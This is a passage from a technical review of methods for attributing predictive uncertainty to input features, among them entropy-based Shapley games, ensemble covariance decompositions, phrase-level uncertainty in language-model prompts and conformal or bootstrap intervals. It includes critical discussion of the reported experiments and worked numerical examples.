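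For a single input, the link is weaker. If the outcome is the larger of two binary features and one of them is 1, the other adds nothing for that input, although it matters for other inputs. A contribution can also be zero by coincidence. In the paper's example, $X$ and $Z$ are independent fair coins and the probability of the outcome is $0.3 + 0.4X - 0.2Z$. For an input with $X = Z = 1$, learning $X$ moves the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, but the probability given both features is 0.5. Since 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5, $X$ adds nothing to the empty coalition in the KL game. Watson and colleagues prove that such exact coincidences have probability zero for a randomly chosen distribution, but they warn that near-coincidences may be common in finite samples.

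The Shapley values are harder to interpret because they average over coalitions. An individual KL attribution can also be negative, although the sum never is. In the same example, $X$ gets 0.06 bits and $Z$ gets −0.03. $Z$'s attribution is negative because learning $Z$ before $X$ moves the probability from 0.4 to 0.3, further from its final value of 0.5.

The theorem fails in both directions for the averaged-entropy game. In $Y \sim \mathcal N(X, Z^2)$, the outcome depends on $X$, yet $X$ never gets any credit. Conversely, suppose a switch determines whether the outcome is a fair coin toss or a copy of a second feature, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The switch alone gives no information about the outcome, which is 50:50 either way. But it controls whether the second feature determines the outcome, so it gets half a bit of credit when it selects the coin toss and minus half a bit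 when it selects the copy.

Watson and colleagues nevertheless use the averaged-entropy game in all their experiments. The other games need the distribution $p(Y \mid x_S)$ for every coalition, and $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. The averaged-entropy game needs only a function that returns an uncertainty for a complete input, and ordinary SHAP software can explain that uncertainty as if it were a prediction. The game's value for a coalition is the local entropy minus the information that the missing features would provide about the outcome. With an ensemble, the uncertainty function can return the total entropy or only its aleatoric or epistemic part, although Wimmer and colleagues' objections to that split also apply here.

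The choice of reference also determines how much uncertainty there is to divide. Under the averaged-entropy game, the attributions of an input with average entropy add up to zero, even if its outcome is very uncertain. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) presents a method to account for all the entropy of an image classifier's prediction. The method uses a generative model to find a similar image that the classifier puts in the same class with almost no uncertainty, then follows a path from that image to the original and adds up how each pixel's changes affect the entropy. Because the reference has almost no entropy, the attributions add up to nearly the whole entropy of the prediction.

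### What the experiments found

Watson and colleagues modified a standard simulation by Jerome Friedman to test whether the method separates a feature's effect on the mean from its effect on the spread. The data have ten independent features, and the outcome's mean depends only on features 6 to 10, while its standard deviation depends only on features 1 to 5. They fitted one gradient-boosted model to 2,000 examples to predict the outcome and a second to predict the log of the first model's squared errors. For Gaussian noise, entropy is a constant plus half the log variance, so explaining the second model amounts to explaining the entropy.

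The attributions separated the two groups well. For feature 4, which affects only the spread, 90% of the attributions lay between −0.09 and 0.10 in the model of the mean, and between −0.48 and 1.03 in the model of the spread. For feature 9, which affects only the mean, the ranges were −4.59 to 4.13 in the model of the mean and −0.05 to 0.13 in the model of the spread.

These ranges come from a conformal procedure, which fits the model on half the data, computes attributions on the other half and takes their quantiles. A new case's attribution then falls inside the range with a guaranteed probability, and observed coverage was close to the 90% target for every feature. The ranges describe how an attribution varies from one input to another. Although they resemble credible intervals, they would be just as wide if every individual attribution were known exactly.

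In a harder version of the simulation, Watson and colleagues used 5,000 examples and deleted up to half the feature values at random. They ranked the features by the absolute size of their attributions in the model of the spread. With half the values missing, the area under the curve was 0.682, meaning a relevant feature ranked above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time. Such a ranking could help someone decide which missing values to collect, though with this much data missing it would often be wrong.

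The covariate-shift experiment used four medical and signal-processing data sets with two classes each. Watson and colleagues trained boosted trees on 80% of each data set and added a little Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen feature in the remaining 20%. The altered feature then received large positive or negative uncertainty attributions, even though its values rarely left the range seen in training. The experiment did not include ordinary SHAP values for comparison. They may well have identified the same feature, because with two classes entropy depends only on the predicted probability.

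Another simulation tested how well the method estimates attributions whose exact values are known. It used four correlated features, and no technique for filling in absent features was always best, but those that modelled the correlations tended to do better when the correlations were strong. Uncertainty attributions are harder to estimate than ordinary ones, because the analyst has to estimate the variance from the errors of a model that is itself an estimate.

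### Shuffling a feature

A cheaper approach scores each feature over a whole data set. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the test cases and measures how much worse the model performs. Wood, Papamarkou and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty*, measure the change in predictive entropy instead:

$$\mathbb E\big[H(Y \mid X_{-j}, \tilde X_j) - H(Y \mid X)\big],$$

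where $X_{-j}$ contains the other features and $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled one. The score needs no labels.

But the entropy score doesn't identify the features that drive the uncertainty. Wood and colleagues prove that it is zero for any feature that is independent of the others. In $Y \sim \mathcal N(X, Z^2)$, shuffling $Z$ makes some outcomes more uncertain and others less, but the average stays the same, so $Z$ gets a score of zero even though all the variation in entropy comes from $Z$. Wood and colleagues also prove that the score is always zero under a common refinement of permutation importance, which draws the new values conditionally on the other features to avoid unrealistic combinations.

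The score instead measures how much a model's confidence depends on its features being consistent with each other. In one simulation, Wood and colleagues trained a random forest on 3,750 examples in which four of ten features determined the class. When they replaced an irrelevant feature with a copy of a relevant one, the relevant feature's importance fell on the usual measure, because the copy supplied the same information. On the entropy measure, both ranked highest, because shuffling either one created contradictory values that never occurred in the training data. Copying an irrelevant feature raised the entropy score only slightly. Wood and colleagues recommend using the two measures together, because a feature that matters for accuracy but has an entropy score of zero carries information that the others don't.

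### Forecasts with several outcomes

A weather or electricity forecast covers many hours, and a feature can affect how uncertain the forecast is for each hour or how strongly the hours depend on each other. Koenen and colleagues define an averaged-entropy game at three levels for an ordered outcome $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$. Level 1 uses the entropy of each $Y_t$ separately, Level 2 uses the entropy of each $Y_t$ given the earlier ones, and Level 3 uses the joint entropy of all of them.

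Joint entropy obeys a chain rule, $H(Y_1, \dots, Y_T) = \sum_t H(Y_t \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})$, and Shapley values are linear in the value function, so a feature's Level 2 attributions add up to its Level 3 attribution. The total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. It is zero if the outcomes are independent and positive otherwise. Linearity also implies that a feature's contribution to the total correlation is the sum of its Level 1 attributions minus its Level 3 attribution.

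Suppose a forecast covers two hours, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a feature raises the correlation between them from 0 to 0.9 without changing anything else. At Level 1 the feature gets zero for both hours, so analyzing each hour separately would miss its effect. At Level 2 it gets zero for the first hour and −0.83 nats for the second, because the first hour now largely determines the second. Its Level 3 attribution is −0.83 nats, and its contribution to the total correlation is 0.83 nats.

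A planner who has to buy enough electricity for both hours can face more uncertainty even when the joint attribution is negative. In this example, the joint entropy falls, but the standard deviation of the total over the two hours rises from 1.41 to 1.95 because the errors no longer offset each other.

Koenen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Gaussian forecast with four features whose roles they knew. The feature that affected only the mean received an attribution of zero at every level. The feature that affected only the correlations received zero at Level 1 and the largest negative attributions at Level 2. They also trained a model to forecast bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the joint entropy of the forecast and strongly increased the dependence between the blocks.

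For electricity demand, Koenen and colleagues compared DeepAR, which forecasts one step at a time with a Gaussian distribution, and Chronos, a pretrained model used without further training. The mean absolute errors were almost equal, at 0.127 and 0.13. Over 100 forecasts, contributions to the total correlation made up a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos. They interpret this share as a measure of how much joint structure a forecaster has learned. However, the attributions measure departures from the population average, so a model with strong but constant correlations between hours would have a share of zero. The share also doesn't show whether the correlations are right. For Chronos, it depended substantially on the entropy estimator, probably because the forecasts were far from Gaussian.

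### Ambiguous words in a prompt

The features can also be phrases in a question. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the uncertainty of a language model's answer among the question's ambiguous phrases. Its method, ShaQ, treats each phrase as a player. A coalition's value is the mutual information between the answer and the clarifications of its phrases, so a phrase gets credit for the entropy that clarifying it would remove.

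The question "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" is ambiguous if "the city" could mean two places and "how tall" could mean to the roof or to the tip of the antenna. If all four readings are equally likely and give different answers, the total entropy is 2 bits, with 1 bit attributed to each phrase. If the building in one of the cities has no antenna, the four readings give only three different answers, and the total is 1.5 bits, with 1 bit attributed to "the city" and 0.5 to "how tall".

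In ShaQ, one language model finds the ambiguous phrases and another writes possible clarifications. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups answers that mean the same thing. To get the answer distribution for a smaller coalition, ShaQ averages these results over the phrases left unclarified. Averaging requires no further answers from the model and guarantees that no phrase gets a negative attribution.

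A simpler method would measure how much entropy each phrase removes once all the others are clear. If two phrases have two equally likely readings each, and the answer is yes under only one of the four combinations, the answer's total entropy is 0.81 bits. The simpler method would give each phrase 0.50 bits, which adds up to 1.00. The Shapley values are about 0.41 bits each and sum to the total. Lee and colleagues motivate their approach with phrases whose meanings depend on each other. For example, if "the man in the suit" is a bank robber, "the bank" is not a riverbank. But ShaQ's averaging step assumes that clarifications are independent, so it would still include the combination of a bank robber and a riverbank.

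Lee and colleagues first tested how well the total separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the area under the curve with GPT-4 was 0.66, against 0.61 for ICE, an earlier method that clarifies the whole question at once. With GPT-5.4 mini, ICE did slightly better, at 0.65 against 0.64. On AmbiEnt, a set of logical inferences from ambiguous sentences, ShaQ reached 0.78 and no other method exceeded 0.60. The Shapley values add up to the same mutual information that ICE estimates, so the gains must come from better clarifications, grouping or sampling and are not evidence for the Shapley division.

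A second experiment did use the division, with a language model playing the user and rewriting ambiguous questions after seeing the uncertainty scores. With ShaQ's scores for each phrase, the rewriting reduced the entropy of the answers by 10% and changed 5.5 words on average. The best alternative, a single score based on the entropy of the answers' meanings, gave a reduction almost as large, 9%, but changed 6.5 words.

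### The variance of a Shapley value

An uncertainty attribution is itself an attribution, so it has its own attribution uncertainty. In the diabetes example, glucose contributes either 0.286 or 0.173 nats to the entropy, depending on the order of the features. Averaging over 100 random orders gives an estimated share of 0.229 nats, with a standard error of 0.006. Sampling more orders would reduce this error but would not make the patient's outcome more predictable.

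The two ideas are easiest to confuse when both use variance. If the model is uncertain, each coalition's value $v(S)$ has a variance. The variance of the Shapley values of $v$ measures attribution uncertainty. Using $\mathrm{Var}[v(S)]$ as the value function of a new game instead gives Shapley values that divide the variance of the prediction among the features. Chau and colleagues prove that the results generally differ, because the variance of a Shapley value also depends on the covariances between coalition values.

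In the earlier Gaussian process example, three of the four coalition values each had a variance of 0.0016. If the errors are independent, the variance of glucose's Shapley value is a quarter of the sum of these variances, or 0.0012.

In the variance game, glucose adds 0.0016 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.0008. BMI's share is the same. These shares add up to 0.0016, the variance of the prediction, while the variances of the two Shapley values add up to 0.0024. If the errors correlate at 0.9 instead, the variance of each Shapley value falls to 0.00048, but each share in the variance game is still 0.0008 because it does not depend on the correlations. The variance of a feature's Shapley value (attribution uncertainty) can therefore be larger or smaller than the feature's share of the prediction's variance (uncertainty attribution).

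Chau and colleagues conclude that methods based on a variance game cannot measure the uncertainty of an explanation, because these methods explain the variance of the model. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) seem to show the opposite in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*. They use the same variation in attributions between models to divide the variance of the prediction among the features.

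### How covariance connects the two

Bley and colleagues explain the same input with each of the $M$ models in an ensemble and compute the covariance matrix of the results. If each model's attributions add up to its prediction $y$, the variance of a sum gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i \phi_i\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, \phi_j).$$

The whole matrix therefore divides the predictive variance among features and pairs of features. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual attributions, which are the attribution uncertainty due to the model. They do not generally add up to the predictive variance, because their sum leaves out the off-diagonal entries. Bley and colleagues split each off-diagonal contribution equally between its two features, which gives one number per feature, and these numbers do add up to the predictive variance. The number for feature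 $j$ is the sum of its row, $\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_j, y)$.

The off-diagonal entries can greatly change the matrix's sum. In the earlier case of two equally probable models that swap the attributions 0.40 and 0.10, each attribution has a variance of 0.0225 and their covariance is −0.0225. The entries therefore sum to zero, as they should, because both models predict the same risk.

A milder version of this is common when two features correlate in the training data. The data then determine the sum of their coefficients well but not each coefficient separately, and the errors in the two coefficients are negatively correlated. For linear models with a reference of zero, Bley and colleagues show that the entry for two features is the covariance of their coefficients times the product of the feature values. Suppose the two coefficients correlate at −0.9 and each attribution has a standard deviation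 of 0.05. The table compares a patient whose glucose and BMI are both above average with one whose glucose is above average but whose BMI is below average.

| | Both above average | Glucose above, BMI below |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each attribution | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Covariance of the two attributions | −0.00225 | 0.00225 |
| Variance of the prediction | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |
| Each feature's share of that variance | 0.00025 | 0.00475 |

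The attribution uncertainty is the same for both patients, but the predictive variance is 19 times larger for the second. Few people in the training data had the second patient's combination of feature values, so the models' predictions for that patient differ. For the first patient, the variance of each feature's attribution is ten times that feature's share of the predictive variance.

*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) considers a game in which a coalition's value is the variance of the sum of its members' random quantities, and proves that each member's Shapley value is the covariance of its quantity with the total. If the quantities are the attributions, this covariance is Bley and colleagues' row sum, which links the matrix to the variance game.

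The row sums equal the Shapley values of the variance game that Chau and colleagues discuss if the value of the empty coalition is known and the features do not interact. Each $v(S)$ is then a constant plus the sum of the attributions in $S$, so the two games are the same. The row sum equals the variance of $\phi_j$ only if the covariances of $\phi_j$ with the other attributions add up to zero. When all these conditions hold, a feature's attribution uncertainty equals its share of the predictive variance. The simplest case is a linear model with independent coefficients. The results of Chau and colleagues and of Bley and colleagues are therefore compatible.

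When features interact, all three quantities can differ. Suppose the errors in the Gaussian process example are still independent, but the standard deviations are 0.06 for glucose alone, 0.02 for BMI alone and 0.04 for the two together.

| | Glucose | BMI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the Shapley value | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| Shapley value of the variance game | 0.0024 | −0.0008 | 0.0016 |
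| Covariance with the prediction | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |

The variance game and the covariances both divide the full predictive variance of 0.0016 among the features, but they assign different shares. BMI gets a negative share in the variance game because the predictive variance is lower for a patient with high BMI and average glucose than for one with average BMI and high glucose.

Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the difference between the prediction and the output for the reference, rather than to the prediction itself, and models can disagree about both outputs. The entries of the attributions' covariance matrix therefore add up to the variance of that difference, which can differ from the predictive variance. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05, the reference output has one of 0.04, and their correlation is 0.5, the entries add up to 0.0021, while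 the predictive variance is 0.0025.

Sampling noise in the explainer causes another discrepancy. Schiller and Chiaburu evaluate uncertainty attributions taken from the diagonal. They restrict the approach to deterministic explainers that are linear in the prediction, and exclude LIME and versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling. If the models' exact attributions have a standard deviation of 0.05 and sampling adds noise of 0.03, the diagonal entry rises from 0.0025 to 0.0034, although the predictions are no more uncertain. The covariance with the prediction is less sensitive, because independent noise with a mean of zero does not covary with the prediction and so leaves the expected row sum unchanged.

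The method divides variance, so it applies to entropy only approximately. When an ensemble's members disagree slightly about a probability $p$, the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters is about $\mathrm{Var}(y)/2p(1-p)$, as described earlier. Dividing the row sums by $2p(1-p)$ therefore splits the epistemic part of the entropy among the features. The covariance matrix does not capture the aleatoric part. If every member gives an outcome a probability of $1/2$, the predictive entropy is one bit, but every attribution has zero covariance with the prediction.

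Bley and colleagues compared the summaries on seven regression data sets with ensembles of ten networks. They removed the highest-ranked features first and plotted the ensemble's remaining variance, so a smaller area under the curve means the variance fell faster. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the area averaged 0.269 for the diagonal and 0.284 for the row sums. Applying the same propagation directly to the variance gave 0.288, and sampled Shapley values of the variance gave 0.303. The diagonal was best or tied for best on six of the seven data sets. The four methods ranked in the same order with Monte Carlo dropout.

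On these data, ranking features by the variance of their attributions identified the sources of predictive variance better than ranking them by a summary that sums to the predictive variance. Bley and colleagues suggest that the off-diagonal entries describe the model only near the original input and become unreliable as more features are removed. The test also measures only how well the features are ranked, so it cannot detect that the diagonal entries do not sum to the predictive variance.

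The off-diagonal entries were useful in a study of German electricity prices. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to forecast the next day's prices and examined three days in February 2020 when a storm produced exceptional amounts of wind power. The diagonal entries attributed much of the forecast's variance to high renewable production. The strongest off-diagonal entries linked high production with low demand around midnight, so the researchers then looked at demand minus renewable production. Over the whole month, the ensemble's variance tended to be high when this difference was low.

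## Do these measures identify unreliable attributions?

An uncertainty measure is useful if attributions with high uncertainty tend to have larger errors. Testing this directly requires the true attribution. For sampling uncertainty, an analyst can compute it by evaluating every coalition or approximate it by running the explainer for much longer, as in the calibration test of BayesLIME. For model uncertainty, it is the attribution under the function that generated the data, which researchers know only in simulations.

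Most studies therefore use a substitute, most often stability, which means that the attribution stays the same when someone reruns the explainer, retrains the model or slightly changes the input. But longer LIME runs on the diabetes patient would converge on 0.333 for glucose, although the Shapley value for glucose is 0.30. And if a small change in the input alters how the model uses its features, a correct attribution should change too.

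Intervals can have the right coverage on average without showing which attributions are unreliable. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 for half the attributions and 0.05 for the other half. An interval of ±0.082 around every estimate covers practically all of the first group and 90% of the second, or 95% overall, yet every interval is equally wide. Researchers can also add pure noise features and check how much credit those features get. However, a model trained on few examples may use a noise feature, and a correct attribution would then give it credit.

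### The prediction's uncertainty as a warning

The warning that takes the least compute is the uncertainty of the prediction itself. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose checking a prediction's epistemic uncertainty before explaining it. If it is high, the software skips the explanation or switches to an explainer that uses more compute. They measure this uncertainty by the variance of the predicted probability across an ensemble or dropout passes, and use neither entropy nor the variance of the attributions. Fifty dropout passes take 1% as much compute as the 5,000 queries of a LIME explanation.

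They measure stability with Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They report strong negative correlations between uncertainty and stability on most of their data, but they calculated these from averages at each level of added noise. More noise raises average uncertainty and lowers average stability, so the correlation can be −1 even if, at any given noise level, the uncertain inputs have explanations as stable as the rest. Their test on photographs of tomato leaves used a different similarity score and seven noise levels, and the correlation was exactly −1.0 for both explainers.

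A test on individual cases is more informative. Mikriukov and colleagues explained a random forest's predictions for 500 inputs at ten noise levels. They called an explanation stable if its τ with the noise-free explanation was at least 0.7, meaning that about 85% of feature pairs kept their order. They then rejected the highest-variance half of the 5,000 cases. The first and last columns below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

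| Data set | Stable overall | Stable in the kept half | Stable in the rejected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% | 55% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

For beans and rice, nearly all the kept explanations were stable, but so were most of the rejected ones. For wine, the kept half was only slightly better than the full set. With LIME explanations of a neural network on the wine data, rejecting half the cases lowered the average τ from 0.747 to 0.725.

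The forest's explanations were also all correct in one sense, because TreeSHAP, the software used here, calculates Shapley values for tree models exactly. When a ranking changed, the noise had moved the input to a region where the forest uses its features differently. The variance therefore predicted how quickly the correct attribution changes between nearby inputs, rather than the attribution's error.

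The researchers tried to measure correctness in two further experiments. In one, they replaced the top-ranked features with their training medians and recorded the squared change in log-odds. The change was much larger for inputs with low variance, which they interpret as a sign of more faithful explanations. But confident predictions can also produce larger changes because their log-odds start further from zero. If replacing every feature returns the log-odds to zero, the squared change is 16 for an input that started at 4 and 0.25 for one that started at 0.5, even if both explanations are perfect.

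In the other experiment, they added up to ten noise features for every real one, retrained the models and calculated the signal mass, which is the share of the total absolute attribution that goes to the real features. Signal mass was higher for inputs with low variance. However, it also depends on the size of the real features' attributions. Suppose the noise features get a total of 0.2 for each of two inputs. The signal mass is 91% if the real features get 2.0 and 60% if they get 0.3, although the noise features get the same amount in both cases.

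The proposal to use an explainer that needs more computation for uncertain inputs remains untested. Using more perturbations reduces only sampling uncertainty, so the extra computation may not help where the models in an ensemble disagree. Predictive variance also does not reflect differences in attributions that cancel out in the prediction, as with the two models described earlier that swap the attributions of glucose and BMI.

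*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* proposes withholding explanations of epistemically uncertain predictions. One of its uncertainty measures is the standard split of predictive entropy, computed for a random forest. However, the SHAP values in its experiments explain a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the entropies describe a different model from the one being explained.

The direct evidence for withholding explanations consists of two examples. In data on 214 glass samples, the most uncertain input was an outlier on its two top-ranked features. For the most uncertain handwritten digit, the explanation was the nearest training image from another class, which gave the user no information. A measure based on nearest neighbours, not mutual information, identified both cases. The paper does not compare the robustness of rejected and accepted SHAP explanations.

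The paper does report a positive rank correlation between the aleatoric part of the entropy and instability on all ten data sets, ranging from 0.14 to 0.56. Instability was scored by the same kind of ratio as in the BayesLIME stability test. This is modest evidence that an entropy of the prediction can indicate fragile explanations. The case for mutual information is much weaker, because rejecting the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised the correlation on four data sets and lowered it on five.

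### The spread of the attributions themselves

In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) tested the standard deviation of the attributions across ensemble members or random passes through a network. They argue that this standard deviation should rise when the network loses what it has learned. They checked this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and by training the network on shuffled labels.

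On Californian house prices, an ensemble passed both checks with each of the two explainers tested, guided backpropagation (a gradient method) and LIME. Dropout passed two of these four checks. Flipout, which samples weights from a learned Gaussian, passed one, and DropConnect, which switches off weights instead of units, passed none. The paper's conclusion that dropout always passes is inconsistent with its two failures.

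Dropout passed all four checks on CIFAR-10 photographs, but by a looser criterion. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye checked whether the standard deviation map had changed, not whether its values had risen. In their integrated gradients example, randomising the weights left both the mean map and the standard deviation map almost blank, which suggests that the measured uncertainty fell. The check that trained the model on shuffled labels also counted as a pass, although the standard deviation maps for integrated gradients still had a similarity of 0.894 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

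The checks also depend on the scale of the network's outputs. If random weights make every gradient ten times smaller, the standard deviation falls tenfold, even though the draws disagree just as much relative to their size. Entropy has the same problem, since it would fall by 2.3 nats. A measure that rises when a network's weights are randomized may also still fail to distinguish good attributions from bad ones in a working network.

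Madaan and colleagues examined whether large attributions are more or less uncertain than small ones. They measured the spread of each feature's attributions over 100 reruns of the explainer and found almost no correlation between this spread and the feature's attribution. The correlation averaged 0.13 for the diabetes records and 0.01 for synthetic data with 100 features. Their formula appears to use signed attributions, so it could miss a pattern in which strongly positive and strongly negative attributions are both uncertain.

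The result concerns the size of attributions rather than their error. If the explainer adds the same amount of noise to every feature, the correlation is zero, but large attributions are still more reliable relative to their size. For example, a standard deviation of 0.014 is about 5% of an attribution of 0.30 but 70% of an attribution of 0.02.

Madaan and colleagues wanted the most important features to have the least uncertainty, so they changed LIME to vary those features over a wider range. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation for the top feature fell from 0.011 to 0.0092, but for the top two it rose from 0.0117 to 0.013. Widening the range also changes which linear model fits best, so a smaller standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error.

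The evaluation by Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues shows how much the results of the substitutes can conflict. They computed the variance of each attribution across dropout or DropConnect passes and used it to explain the variance of the prediction, since the covariance matrix links the two. They scored the results with eight metrics on wine quality ratings and handwritten digits. Entropy appears only in the complexity score, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the features. The table gives five of the metrics for the wine data with dropout.

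| Metric | Better if | Integrated gradients | Sampled SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between reruns (rank correlation) | higher | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Agreement between reruns (cosine similarity) | higher | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Complexity (nats) | lower | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Relative change after small input changes | lower | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rise in rank of a feature set to an extreme value | higher | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |

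With sampled SHAP, the ranking of the features is practically random from one run to the next, yet the cosine similarity is 0.964. The complexity score is close to its maximum for 11 features, $\ln 11 = 2.40$ nats, so the variances are nearly equal. The explainer's own noise, which is similar for every feature, probably outweighs the differences that come from the model. Two vectors with nearly equal entries point in almost the same direction, even if their rankings are unrelated. This may also be why sampled SHAP gets the best score for small input changes.

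The last metric is hard to interpret because its scale is lopsided. A feature that moves from last place to first scores 0.91, while one that moves from first to last scores −10. A random ranking would average about −0.65, so sampled SHAP's score of −0.50 is close to chance. All methods had negative scores on the digits, which the lopsided scale may partly explain.

One of the remaining metrics compares the measured variances with a first-order calculation of how dropout noise should affect the attributions. Both this metric and the rise in rank are meant to show whether uncertainty reaches the right features, but on the wine data the rank correlation between them stayed between −0.11 and 0.09. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics are complementary and that no single one is sufficient. None of the eight metrics compares an attribution's variance with its error.

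### Intervals and resampling

Several other methods estimate uncertainty in attributions without using entropy. In *But Are You Sure?*, Charles Marx and colleagues (2023) construct sets of explanations that, with high probability, contain the explanation of the best possible model, even though that model is unknown. GPEC, from Davin Hill and colleagues, fits a Gaussian process to an explainer's attributions, with a kernel that reflects how complicated the nearby decision boundary is. Users can treat a high variance as a warning that attributions may change abruptly around an input. But an exact attribution near a complicated boundary would also get a high uncertainty.

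The most informative test so far is a simulation with known importances in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026). The paper studies a feature's importance over a whole population. A coalition's value is the negative of the mean squared difference between the prediction from all features and the average prediction given the coalition's features. Each of the $n$ cases in the data gives one estimate of a feature's Shapley value in this game. The feature's importance is the average of these estimates, and its 95% interval is ±1.96 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$.

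The squared differences need a correction because the software estimates the average prediction from a limited number of draws, and squaring a noisy estimate adds its variance. With 20 draws and a variance of 4 per draw, this would add 0.2. The method therefore splits the draws into two independent halves, calculates the difference from each half and multiplies the two differences, so that the errors cancel on average.

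With 500 cases and five independent features, the intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for that pair contained it in only 73% and 68% of 60 simulations. The average width for the first of these features barely changed, from 1.12 without correlation to 1.15 with it, so width was almost no help in detecting the problem. If the estimates were unbiased, 73% coverage means that their actual spread was about 1.8 times the reported one. The entropy of the reported Gaussian rose by only 0.03 nats between the two settings and was about 0.6 nats too low in the correlated one. Entropy fails in the same way as width because both use the same faulty standard error.

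According to Gnasso, more data does not restore the coverage. The paper recommends estimating the variance with the bootstrap or treating strongly correlated features as a group.

Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, apply the conformal approach to whole types of data, such as brain scans and protein measurements, instead of single features. They use half of the data to fit a model for each combination of data types. On the other half, they use Shapley values to calculate how much each type reduces the prediction error for each case. They then estimate how the quantiles of these values depend on the case's characteristics. This allows the intervals to be wider for some kinds of patient than for others, unlike the conformal ranges of Watson and colleagues.

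These intervals give a predicted range for the Shapley value that the fitted models would produce for a new case once its outcome is known. The models stay fixed, so a wide interval reflects variation between cases and outcomes, not how much the value would change after retraining. The main experiments evaluate the method by how well the selected data types predict the outcome. In data on 557 people from an Alzheimer's study, accuracy improved quickly as the number of selected data types increased to two of the three.

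Chandy and colleagues also report p-values for subgroups, some as small as $10^{-15}$. They computed these with a t-test that treats many values of one fitted function as independent observations. Those values share the function's errors, so the p-values are probably far too small.

Resampling can include the uncertainty from retraining. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, draw bootstrap samples, refit the model to each one and add up a feature's absolute SHAP values over the cases left out of that sample. They summarise the resulting distribution of totals by

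$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the total is exactly zero, $m_j$ is the median of the non-zero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A feature with a median of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 scores 2.4, ahead of one with 1.0 and 0.5, which scores 2.0. Because the formula treats exact zeros separately, it doesn't need the totals to have a density.

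Low uncertainty about predictions is not enough to show that attributions are reliable. In one of their examples, with 7,129 gene measurements for each of 72 leukaemia patients, three models trained on different splits of the data all classified their test cases perfectly, but the models' top three genes differed.

In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten features carried any signal. RoSHAP ranked eight of them in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or only ten. SHAP values from a single model ranked five in the top 12 and gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero, which placed it 669th. This is good evidence for refitting, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty terms in RoSHAP's formula help. The comparison did not include ranking features by their plain average over the same refits, which might work just as well.

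Xiang and colleagues also prove that the totals are approximately Gaussian if the attributions of different cases are independent. That assumption is doubtful here because every refit changes the attributions of all cases at once. For example, if some refits use one of two interchangeable features and the rest use the other, the distribution of totals can have two peaks no matter how many cases there are.

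### Entropy against variance

No study appears to have compared the entropy of an attribution with its variance or interval width as a predictor of its error. Variance should in theory do well. If the posterior is correct, its variance is by definition the expected squared error of its mean, so no other summary of the posterior can predict the squared error better.

For a discrete question, the best predictor of a mistake is the probability that the most likely answer is wrong. Entropy can rank cases differently. Suppose glucose and BMI each have a 50% chance of being the top feature. The best guess is wrong half the time, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are instead 60% for glucose and 20% each for BMI and age, the best guess is wrong 40% of the time, but the entropy is higher, at 1.37 bits.

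Entropy could still do better than variance in practice, because computed posteriors are approximations. For example, a few badly trained networks in an ensemble can greatly inflate the variance while changing the entropy much less.

A direct test could start with a known function of eight features that includes interactions, with some pairs of features correlated at 0.9. Researchers would draw 50 training sets, half with 200 examples and half with 2,000. For each set, they would take 100 networks from an approximate posterior and explain the same 100 inputs with every network. With one fixed reference input, 256 queries give exact Shapley values for a network or for the true function. Explaining the networks would take 500,000 explanations and 128 million queries, which is feasible for small networks. Repeating the test with a bootstrap ensemble, a seed ensemble and a Laplace approximation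 would show how much the results depend on the posterior. Rerunning a sampling explainer on the same networks would add sampling error, which researchers could separate from model error by using the exact values.

The test would yield 40,000 attributions with known errors. For each attribution, the researchers would record its standard deviation, the width of its 95% interval, a nearest-neighbour estimate of its entropy and the entropy of its sign, along with the variance and mutual information of the prediction. For each measure, they would then discard the fifth of the attributions with the highest uncertainty. They would compare the measures by the average error and the share of wrong signs among the remaining attributions.

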